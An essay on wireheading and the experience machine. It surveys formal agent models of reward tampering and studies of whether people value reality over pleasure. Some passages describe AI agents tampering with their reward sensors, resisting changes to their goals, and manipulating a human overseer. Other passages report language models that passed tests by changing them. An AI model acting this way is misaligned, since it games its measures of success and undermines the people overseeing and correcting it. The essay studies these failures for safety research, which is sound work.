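Survivor's guilt is a more plausible explanation. If the engineer would spend thirty years miserable because she had let the passengers drown, she might prefer to die even if she cared only about her own feelings. So people sometimes dying for others does not by itself refute egoism. It would be better evidence against egoism if the engineer still stayed when she knew she could take a drug that would remove the memory and the guilt.

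A reader of de Blanc's post offers such a case. Your best friend is dying, and you must choose between two pills. One cures him but convinces you for the rest of your life that he died. The other lets him die but convinces you that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The reader expects you to choose the cure. Another reader replies that hallucinations you could not distinguish from your friend might be as conscious as he is. But the conversations are not essential to the case. Without them, you are choosing between your friend's life and a false belief that he recovered.

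Another reader asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you knew you would forget it and face no other consequences. Most people would say no, but they might be trying to sound decent, and one reader doubted that anyone could guarantee the conditions. The two pills are a better test because the choice that benefits the friend also causes the chooser years of grief.

### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

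A defender of the argument can still say that you choose the cure because you now enjoy thinking of yourself as someone who would save a friend. This reply doesn't depend on future pleasure, so erasing your memory doesn't refute it.

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore explains why this reply changes the subject. When he wants a glass of port, the idea of drinking it may give him pleasure, and that pleasure may help cause his desire. But he already has this pleasure, so what he is trying to get must be the port itself. Moore credits another philosopher, F. H. Bradley, with the distinction between "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure". A pleasant thought of your friend's recovery can move you to save him, but what you want is his recovery.

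Choosing in order to feel good later is easy to confuse with choosing because of a present feeling. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick describes psychological hedonism as the view that pleasures or pains, "actual or prospective", always determine what we choose to do. If prospective pleasures determine our choices, we choose in order to feel good later. But if actual pleasures determine them, a person might always follow her present feelings and still be choosing for the sake of a stranger.

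Moore also argues that if he wanted only pleasure, he would have no reason to choose port over bitter wormwood. This argument is less persuasive because a hedonist can choose the drink he expects to enjoy more, just as a traveller can choose the faster train without caring about trains.

Peter Carruthers's recent theory of motivation gives present feelings a central role. According to the bookseller Akademika's description of his *Human Motives*, feelings of pleasure and displeasure become part of how we represent our options and make them attractive or repulsive, even if we don't expect them to bring us pleasure later. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers writes that this pleasantness or unpleasantness is the part of a desire that figures directly in decisions, while the urge to act mostly does not.

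Whether this makes people hedonists depends on what pleasure is. Carruthers (2024) thinks hedonism follows if pleasure is a good property of experience itself, but he denies that pleasure is an intrinsic felt quality. On his view, pleasure represents its object as good, somewhat as perception represents an object as being a certain way. The pleasure you take in the thought of your friend's recovery would then present the recovery, rather than the pleasure, as good. Real altruism would therefore be possible even if feelings guide every decision.

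Some people who find wireheading attractive suspect that those who say they value states of the world are mistaking their feelings about predicted states for caring about the states themselves. They ask how anyone can know what their values are about, or discover that they were wrong. If these sceptics wanted something and felt no reward on getting it, they would conclude that they had predicted the reward badly, not that they valued the thing for its own sake.

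Caring directly about a state of the world may add nothing to having feelings about it that guide your choices. But it matters what those feelings respond to. If they responded only to how you expected to feel later, the thought of the pill that deceives you would make you happier than the thought of the cure. Most people seem to be happier at the thought of the cure.

The sceptics can reply that people often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons after they have acted. Feinberg agrees that self-deception is common and finds no logical mistake in the claim that it is universal, but he thinks the claim needs a great deal of evidence, which nobody has supplied. People's reports that they don't want to be wireheads are some evidence against universal self-deception, but they are weak if people understand themselves poorly.

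Sceptics also appeal to how brains learn. If rewards shaped all our desires, it may seem simpler to suppose that we want only rewards. Their opponents reply that an agent's own mind is a tiny part of the world, so it would be surprising if the agent cared about nothing else. The sceptics answer that evolution did not pick human minds at random from all possible minds, and that we already know brains learn from reward.

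But people who learn from the same rewards can learn to want different things. Suppose two children are praised whenever they return something they have found. One grows up returning wallets in order to be praised, and the other because the owners need them. Only the second returns a wallet when nobody will ever know. Feinberg similarly thinks that moral education needs rewards and punishments but succeeds only if people end up willing to do right for its own sake. The history of a desire can explain why someone has it, and perhaps why an electrode would tempt her, but not what would satisfy it.

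### Happiness as one reason among several

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock about a pill that would reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Stock said that such pills would be so much more fun than real research that it couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them.

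He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but points out that an action can have several consequences that matter. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values both the relief and being able to keep writing. To show that all value reduces to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence anyone cares about for its own sake, not just that it is usually one of the consequences they care about, or even the most important one.

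One reader replied that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, valuing it must make him happy. The reader suggested calling the last reason in any chain of reasons "happiness" by convention. This would make the claim true only by changing what the word means. If the engineer's final reason for her choice was the survival of forty strangers, their survival would count as her happiness even if she felt nothing but fear.

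Yudkowsky doesn't think discoveries would be worth much without anyone to enjoy them. He would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them, and he can't think of any lifeless object that he would value as an end in itself. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. Such mixed values need not be a simple sum like Nora's 6 points for being respected and 4 for feeling it. Someone might give 10 points to a real discovery that she enjoys, and none to a false discovery or one that nobody enjoys. She would then refuse Stock's pill even though everything she values includes an experience.

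## Agents that maximise a signal and agents that maximise a modelled world

The paperclip program ran its factory because its programmer had written a utility function that counted paperclips. Often nobody knows how to write such a function, so programmers use reinforcement learning instead. After each action, the agent receives a number, called a reward, and it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers have built formal models of both designs, and these models define wanting the signal of success and wanting the success itself as separate things.

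*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent whose sensor shows a reward of 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses. A moderately intelligent agent can raise its reward only by playing well, but a more intelligent one might discover how to make the sensor always show 1.

Suppose the agent is in a difficult game. It can play safe and get a certain draw, which has a reward of 0, or it can spend its time altering the sensor and lose. A reward-maximising agent gives each action *a* the value

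*ER(a) = Σ P(r | a) · r*,

where *r* is the reward that the sensor will show. The draw scores 0 and altering the sensor scores 1, so the agent alters the sensor.

An agent with a utility function over states of the world instead maximises expected utility, as the ferry engineer did. Its *U(w)* is 1 if it wins the game, 0 if it draws and −1 if it loses. The draw still scores 0, but altering the sensor now scores −1 because the agent loses the game, so it plays for the draw.

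The two agents can make the same predictions about everything that will happen. Both predict that altering the sensor will lead to a lost game and a reading of 1. The reward-maximiser has no false beliefs about the board, but it values the board only as a way of changing the reading.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent do this. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and a program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The first program leaves every observation unchanged.

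Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans its actions to get the most reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it were limited by its goals but not by its intelligence. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

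The agents differ in what gives them utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal, as early as possible | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
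| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

The reinforcement-learning agent need not be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be its probability that the box exists and *m* the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most *pm + (1 − p)*, even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. The first value is larger when

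*p > 1 / (2 − m)*.

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose its goal is to see a winning position on the board, which takes ten steps by playing or three with the box. Using the box is worth at least *p · 2⁻³* and playing is worth at most *2⁻¹⁰*, so the agent will use the box if the probability *p* is greater than 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent can have the box show it a blank screen for ever and never make another wrong prediction.

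The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward and can go on observing everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think the reinforcement-learning agent's case is more like human drug use, because that agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified version of this setting, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to keep its code intact. It can have perfect reward for as long as it survives, so it only has to work on surviving. It would therefore take great care of itself, unlike Niven's wireheads, who die of self-neglect.

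The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it wrote the box's program and can learn little from the output. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three care only about some inner value, while this one is interested in its environment. But its utility also depends only on its history of actions and observations. If two worlds gave it the same history, it would value them equally, however else they differed. Similarly, a man who reads the newspaper only to be surprised has no reason to write his own, but he may not mind whether the news is true. So an agent can refuse to delude itself without valuing states of the world.

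### Utility computed from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent calculate utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He says this is how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film doesn't change his mind about them, because he uses what he sees to update a model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

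A chess agent of this kind would work out the position on the board from what it sees and assign utility to that position. If it considered altering its sensor, its model would predict a lost game with a favourable sensor reading, and the agent would give that future a utility of −1.

Hibbard tests the idea on two very simple environments. In one, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. It sees the switch through a display, which it can also make show anything it chooses. If it never falsifies the display, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is *(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875*. If it always falsified the display, it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5. It can also learn that the display and the switch are different, because the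 old setting reappears whenever it stops falsifying the display.

This agent avoids deluding itself because it needs information to score well. Hibbard points out that if an environment were completely predictable and the agent already had an accurate model of it, further observation would add nothing to its utility. Such an agent wouldn't gain by using the delusion box, but it might not lose anything either. For example, a chess agent that had already won its last game could let its sensor show anything.

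The agent could also try to rewrite its utility function, for example so that a lost game counted as 1. Hibbard proves that his agent would not do this, assuming that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that its environment cannot read or alter its program. The agent would judge the change by its present utility function, which gives a low value to a future full of lost games.

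The result depends on using the present function to judge the future. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares this rule with two others. An agent could instead judge each future step by the function it will have at that step, or judge its whole history by the function it will have at the end. Suppose the chess agent could change its function so that every result of its next ten games counts as 1, but would then lose them all. This would be worth −10 under the present-function rule and close to 10 under either of the others.

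Heinisch's own version of the present-function rule is flawed because the agent assumes that it will keep pursuing its present goals, even when it knows that something will change them. A commenter suggested an agent that correctly predicts what it will do after such a change but still judges the results by its present function. This agent would refuse to make all its games count as wins, and would also plan for the possibility of somebody else changing its goals.

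### Learning what the reward stands for

Hibbard's design requires somebody to write the utility function, which is easy for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses its rewards as evidence about a utility function that it doesn't know. In their model, a referee looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent sees this reward only through its sensor, which it may be able to alter.

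Suppose the chess agent isn't sure which game it is playing. It gives a probability of 2/3 to ordinary chess, in which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a version in which the aim is to lose and a loss is worth 1. A draw is worth 0 in both. If the agent loses and its sensor shows 1, only the second version fits, so the agent becomes certain that the aim was to lose.

An unconstrained agent can exploit this by losing on purpose with the sensor fixed at 1, knowing that it will then be convinced it has done well. It values this plan at 1 and a draw at 0, so it alters the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unconstrained agent values actions exactly as a reward-maximiser does. After it sees a reward *r*, it considers possible only the utility functions that give the present state a value of *r*, so its estimate of the state's utility always equals the reward.

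They remove this incentive by limiting what the agent may do. Let *B(r | w)* be the probability that the sensor will show *r* in world *w*, and let *C(r | w)* be the probability that *w* is really worth *r*, given what the agent believes about the utility function before it acts. The agent may take an action only if

*B(r | w) = C(r | w)*

for every reward *r* and every world *w* that the action might lead to. The table shows how this works in the chess example.

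| Option | Reward | Chance the sensor shows it (*B*) | Chance the result is worth it (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, sensor untouched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lose, sensor untouched | −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | −1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent is not allowed to rig the sensor, because it would then be certain to see a reward that it believes has only a 1 in 3 chance of being correct. It is allowed to lose honestly, but the expected value of losing is only *2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3*, so it plays for the draw.

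Everitt and Hutter show that under this constraint the value of an action reduces to

*V(a) = Σ P(w | a) · C(u) · u(w)*,

where the sum runs over worlds *w* and possible utility functions *u*, and *C(u)* is the probability that the agent gives to *u* before it acts. The reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent can't gain by planning to see a high one. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make anyone more confident that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Fixing the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

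They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, formed by combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. A reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the highest reward. The constrained agent accurately inferred the probabilities of ten possible utility functions, and under most settings the constraint allowed only states with an undistorted sensor.

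With this constraint, designers don't need to list every action that counts as tampering. They do need *B* and *C* to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter offer only partial suggestions for ensuring this. Their proof also covers only one action followed by one reward.

Some tampering passes the test. If the chess agent thought the two versions of the game equally likely, it could swap 1 and −1 on its sensor, because after a loss it would still expect to see each number half the time. It would gain nothing from the swap, but would then learn the opposite of the truth from the reward. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that removing the incentive to tamper does not prevent tampering by accident or by someone else.

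### Which part of the model stands for the world?

One of Heinisch's readers objected that changing the equations makes no difference. The reader argued that any machine has to compute some internal measure of success to decide what to do, so it will always end up changing that measure. The objection fails if the agent uses its present measure to judge the future in which it has changed the measure, as the paperclip program did. Another reader raised the harder problem that the agent has only its sensory data to tell real success from apparent success.

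An agent that maximises a modelled world will pursue the wrong thing if its model is wrong. Hibbard accepts this, but says that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Even an accurate model does not determine which of its parts the agent should value. Hibbard's agent learns its model after somebody has written its utility function, so the function must begin as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent later matches to something in the model. The chess agent's model might contain the pieces on the table, the camera's picture of them, and a record of the position in the referee's notebook. These normally agree, and a careless description of a winning position could match any of them. If it matched the picture, the agent could satisfy its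 utility function by holding a photograph of a won game in front of the camera, even with entirely accurate beliefs.

A sensor is part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can depend entirely on the sensor's reading. Everitt and Hutter construct such a function, which assigns each state the reward that the sensor shows there. An agent with this function would fix its sensor at 1. It would also be hard to teach the agent that this function was wrong, because the function fits every reward the agent could see, whether or not the sensor is accurate.

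Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, calls this the problem of building stable pointers to value. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he says that reward-maximisers have an incentive to hack the system that rewards them, and calls this the easy problem of wireheading. An agent solves it by evaluating plans with its current utility function. The hard problem arises when nobody can write that function down because what the agent should value is in somebody else's head.

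Suppose the chess agent's real task is to please a spectator called Bob, who presses a button when he enjoys a game. Heinisch observes that a clever reward-maximiser could threaten Bob, deceive him, or get somebody else to press the button. Telling the agent to value Bob's approval would stop it from tampering with the button, but it could still manipulate Bob into approving of anything. Everitt and Hutter's constraint doesn't clearly help, because their model assumes the referee's reward is correct before it reaches the sensor. They leave open whether the model captures every important form of wireheading.

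Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment and could model every detail of it. Real agents are part of the world they are trying to understand, and must also reason about themselves. An embedded agent's model of the world is necessarily incomplete, so the agent may delude itself without recognising it.

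### Do agents trained by reward want reward?

The agents in these models already maximise reward or utility, but training an agent with reward may not make it a reward-maximiser. During training, a program adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes argue that these adjustments shape the agent's goals, but that reward need not become one of them.

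On this view, a chess agent that has never altered its sensor has never received a reward for doing so. Training may instead have made it want the things that usually came just before a reward, such as checkmate. If it later learned how the sensor worked, it would use its existing goals to decide whether to alter it. It might even seize control of the sensor to stop further training from changing those goals. An observer could easily mistake this for wireheading, even though the agent would not want reward.

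Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward. If it learns its goal from its rewards, it must work out what they depend on. They might depend on the board or on the sensor's reading, and its past rewards fit both hypotheses if the sensor has always been accurate. The agent can find out which by altering the sensor once. The reward will follow the sensor's reading rather than the board, so the agent will conclude that its goal is a high reading.

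This argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward and plans to get as much reward as possible. Turner denies that training generally produces such an agent. But Demski makes a related argument that doesn't depend on what training usually produces. An agent that wants a high reading will collect at least as much reward as an equally capable agent that wants to win, so no reward can teach it that it has the wrong goal. Turner replies that if the agent comes to care about checkmate before it knows anything about its sensor, later training may do little to change that. Demski doubts that the order makes so much difference. The answer probably depends on the kind of training, and the same rewards could leave different agents with different goals.

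Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 give both sides some support. Models rewarded for code that passed automatic tests sometimes cheated, for instance by changing the tests, and some wrote about what the grader would accept while working out what to do. So training can teach a model to pursue a measure of success at the expense of the task, though it is hard to tell whether the model aims to get the reward, aims to pass the tests or has merely picked up a habit. In other experiments, researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable. These models still cheated, but they misbehaved less in other situations than models that had learned to cheat without permission, so rewarding the same behaviour had evidently taught the two groups different things.

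### Signals and feelings

Everitt and Hutter compare their agents to people deciding whether to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that provides any experiences one chooses. They say a reward-maximiser would enter and a utility agent would not. The comparison is approximate, because neither agent is defined in terms of experience. The reward-maximiser would choose the same actions whether or not seeing a reward of 1 felt like anything.

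Suppose a surgeon offered Nora an implant that would strengthen the signal her brain learns from, without changing how she felt. An agent that maximised that signal would accept. If Nora valued only qualia, the implant itself would give her nothing she wanted.

An agent of Hibbard's kind could also have qualia-only values. If it could feel pleasure, its utility function could refer only to the part of its model that represents its own pleasure. Such an agent would refuse a drug that merely made it believe it had enjoyed the past year, because its model would predict the belief without the enjoyment. But it would accept an electrode that gave it real pleasure. Hibbard's method can stop an agent from deceiving itself about what it values, but it allows the agent to value its own pleasure instead of an outcome such as checkmate.

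## What the experience machine shows about human values

The formal models can describe agents that value only their own pleasure and agents that value outcomes they will never experience, but they can't show which kind people are. As a test, Nozick (1974) asks in *The Experience Machine* whether you would plug into a machine for life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while in the tank you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

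Nozick expects most people to refuse, and argues roughly as follows:

1. If we cared only about our experiences, we would plug in, because the machine offers better experiences than ordinary life.
2. We would not plug in.
3. So we care about something besides our experiences.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. We want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel that we have done them. We care about our own character, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. We may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Nozick then imagines a transformation machine that would make us brave and kind before we entered the tank, and a result machine that would bring about whatever we would have achieved in the world. He finds these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

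Philosophers more often use the example to argue about well-being. In the simple version of that argument that Bramble (2016) gives in *The Experience Machine*, hedonism is false because it implies that plugging in would be best for a person, and it would not be. Bramble also discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman, who finds only a psychological claim about what matters to us in Nozick's 1974 text. That psychological claim, rather than the argument about well-being, bears on whether people have qualia-only values. It is also easier to test, because what people want is direct evidence of what they value but only indirect evidence of what is good for them.

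The experience machine is a better test of qualia-only values than Niven's droud. Someone might refuse the droud because constant bliss sounds monotonous and they would rather feel love, suspense and the pleasure of a good book. Those wants are compatible with qualia-only values, and the machine would satisfy all of them, so a person who still refuses must have some other objection. The machine also changes what people perceive, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box does, whereas a man using a droud can still see the room he is sitting in.

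In 2021, Kelly Inglis tested a scenario closer to the droud, a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, like that of heroin, without any virtual reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, only 5.3 per cent of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future to aim for. Some may have imagined that the pleasure would become boring, although her description ruled this out. Others may have objected to imposing one kind of life on everybody.

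### Leaving a machine you are already in

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's offer because they don't want to give up the life they have. In 2010 he reported an experiment that reversed the choice. In his story, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), someone tells you that you have been living in an experience machine because you were connected by mistake in place of somebody else. You can return to your real life, or stay and have your memory of the conversation erased.

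De Brigard gave the story to 72 American undergraduates, 24 in each of three groups. The groups learned different things about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results:

| Real life outside the machine | Students who chose to leave |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result provides little evidence about hedonism, because people can value reality without valuing it enough to spend their lives in prison for it. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and apparently luxurious. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure easily explains that. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

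Psychologists have found this bias in more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance, although about half should have wanted to if ownership made no difference. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with an expensive, reliable service preferred to keep it, as did about 60 per cent of those with a cheap, unreliable one. Only 6 per cent of each group preferred the other group's service.

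But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation. When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to students, 84 per cent chose to stay in reality. If status quo bias were the only cause, a similar proportion of De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine, but about half left. The comparison is rough because De Brigard didn't test Nozick's story on his own students, and his groups were small. In a group of 24, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 35 to 72 per cent.

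The students may also have had good reasons to stay. Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine meant losing one's relationships, and wanting to keep them is not an irrational attachment to the familiar. De Brigard didn't specify whether the other people in the machine were real, so a student who assumed her mother was in there with her could have stayed for her mother's sake. When De Brigard told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent stayed. Smith gave a similar story to a more varied sample from two countries, stressing that leaving would mean starting again, and 71 per cent stayed.

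### Choosing for a stranger

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to design a story without these distortions. He gave seven versions to first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read only one. In the most carefully balanced version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Students had to say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

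About 55 per cent of the students chose the machine for Boris, a stranger, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the roughly 40-point difference into three steps. Rewriting the story to remove irrelevant features added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Weijers thinks the last two changes both reduce status quo bias. If so, the bias accounts for up to 24 of the 40 points. But 45 per cent of the students still chose a less enjoyable life for Boris because it was real, or for some other reason unrelated to how it would feel.

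The students who chose the machine need not have been hedonists either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone might value reality but give more weight to pleasure. Suppose the machine would give Boris 90 units of pleasure and real life would give him 50, and that living in reality is worth another 30. Life in the machine would then be worth 90 and real life 80. If both lives contained 50 units of pleasure, real life would be worth 80 and life in the machine 50. A person with these mixed values would choose the machine in Weijers's story.

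Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake, although only one of the 73 said in their explanation that they would have chosen that answer. The scenario also raises what critics call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that only pleasure is good for Boris, but think that if you are wrong, reality is worth 10 units to him. The expected value of the real life is *50 + 0.05 × 10 = 50.5*, compared with 50 for the machine. Both lives contain the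 same amount of pleasure, so even a slight doubt about hedonism is enough reason to choose the real one.

This weakens Rowland's result as evidence of how much people value reality. Researchers could find out more by making the machine gradually more pleasant and seeing when people changed their minds. Someone who switched for a single extra unit of pleasure would care very little about reality. Weijers's students faced a trade-off of this kind, but he didn't vary its size.

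### Distrust, pills and other people's company

People might also refuse because they don't believe the story. Among Weijers's students who rejected Nozick's machine, 34 per cent gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would break down. He attributed another 10 per cent of the refusals to overactive imaginations, for instance when students found the machine scary or unnatural. The second count is less convincing, since Nozick himself objects that the machine confines people to an artificial world.

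Philosophical training does not seem to help people keep to the details of the experience machine story. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports that among people who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of others failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. Philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

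In a 1989 book, Nozick gives an example that involves no technology. He asks what sort of life we would wish for our children, and imagines a person who takes pride in his art, his marriage and his family, and never discovers that the critics laugh at his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child, however happy it felt. Distrust of machines or fear of electrodes can't explain their reaction.

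In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would enter an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill". The pill may be less frightening, but it also offers something different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes people feel better without altering what they perceive. Somebody who took it would know whether her friends respected her, and would feel wonderful even if they didn't. That is more like a mild droud than Nozick's tank. Many people may object more to being wrong about the facts than to having feelings that don't fit them.

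Hindriks and Douven also offered a hypothetical pill that would improve people's general functioning, and 89 per cent said they would take it. This suggests that many people would rather become more capable than just feel as if life were going better, though better functioning would probably also make them happier.

In 2018, Weijers surveyed 140 people in the United States about a machine that serves only one person. The user meets no real people but experiences improved versions of all her favourite ones. Forty-two per cent said they should accept a place. He then asked 101 others the same question, but told them that all their family and friends had gone into separate machines and could never be contacted again. Of this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

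Weijers concludes that much of the value people find in reality comes from their existing relationships. It is unclear whether this helps the hedonist. Real life without friends would be lonelier, so someone who cared only about her own feelings would have more reason to plug in. But in both surveys, the machine offers an enjoyable copy of each friend. If people in the first survey refused because a copy would not be the friend, their values were world-directed. The percentages alone don't distinguish this motive from concern for one's own feelings.

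In the first survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week or who were interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept. Weijers warns that some of the associations may be due to chance, because he tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons. A link with depression would make sense if people have mixed values, because unhappy people have more to gain from better feelings.

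### Explaining the intuition away

Some hedonists accept that nearly everybody finds the machine unappealing, but deny that this shows what is good for people. Roger Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation, which Bramble summarises. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment hunted better and won food and status from their companions. We may have inherited these attitudes because they were useful, whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good in themselves.

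Matthew Silverstein explains people's reluctance to enter the experience machine as a result of learning. He argues that the desire to stay in touch with the real world grows stronger because it usually leads to happiness, while the desire for happiness for its own sake weakens because it tends to get in the way of being happy. Eventually people want contact with reality even when it will not make them happy, and they mistake the strength of this desire for insight into what makes a life good.

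Bramble replies that neither explanation accounts for how a desire turns into a judgement about what is good for people in general. He also asks which judgements about well-being would survive such explanations. If evolution or conditioning discredits the judgement that reality is good for us, it may also discredit the judgement that pleasure is good for us, since pleasure had obvious evolutionary uses. He says he strongly feels that the machine would not be best for him, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

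Crisp and Silverstein may be right about well-being, but their explanations support Nozick's claim about what people value. If evolution made us care about honesty, we do care about it, and if we learned to want contact with reality because it usually made us happy, we now want it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer real lives partly for moral reasons, because a scientist outside the machine makes discoveries that help people, while one inside it only seems to. If so, this would distort our judgement about which life is better for the scientist. But anyone who prefers the real life because it helps people values something beyond their own experience.

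Silverstein also makes a stronger claim, that the refusal is an attempt to get pleasure. On this view, people refuse because the idea of the tank upsets them now, much as some people avoid the dentist although they would be better off going. This probably affects some answers, but it is harder to believe that it explains all of them, since Nozick's readers know that the distress would be brief and the pleasure would last for decades. Bramble gives a case in which somebody connects you while you are asleep. You would feel no dread and make no choice, but being connected still seems not to be best for you.

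### Being alone, being deceived and being in a simulation

People who say they want reality may be objecting to several things about the tank. Its user is alone, she is wrong about nearly everything that matters to her, and she lives in a simulation. Each of these can occur without the others, as further cases involving Nora show.

| Nora's situation | Real company | Deceived | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
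| She and her friends knowingly move to a virtual town | Yes | No | Yes |
| She knowingly spends her days on a virtual beach, solving chess problems | No | No | Yes |
| Her friends in the ordinary world fake their respect for her | Yes | Yes | No |
| She enters Nozick's tank | No | Yes | Yes |

In the virtual town, Nora can keep promises, fall out with her friends and earn their respect. On the beach she is alone, but her solutions to the chess problems are correct. Someone could consistently refuse Nozick's tank and happily accept either life, because they might care about having friends and being right without caring what their surroundings are made of.

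The philosopher David Chalmers argues that life in a simulation need not be an illusion. If Nora has always lived in a simulation and believes there is milk in her fridge, her word "milk" may refer to the simulated stuff she has poured on her cereal since childhood. Her fridge does contain some of that, so her belief would be true. The argument works less well for a person who enters a simulation as an adult, since she learned the word from milk that came from cows.

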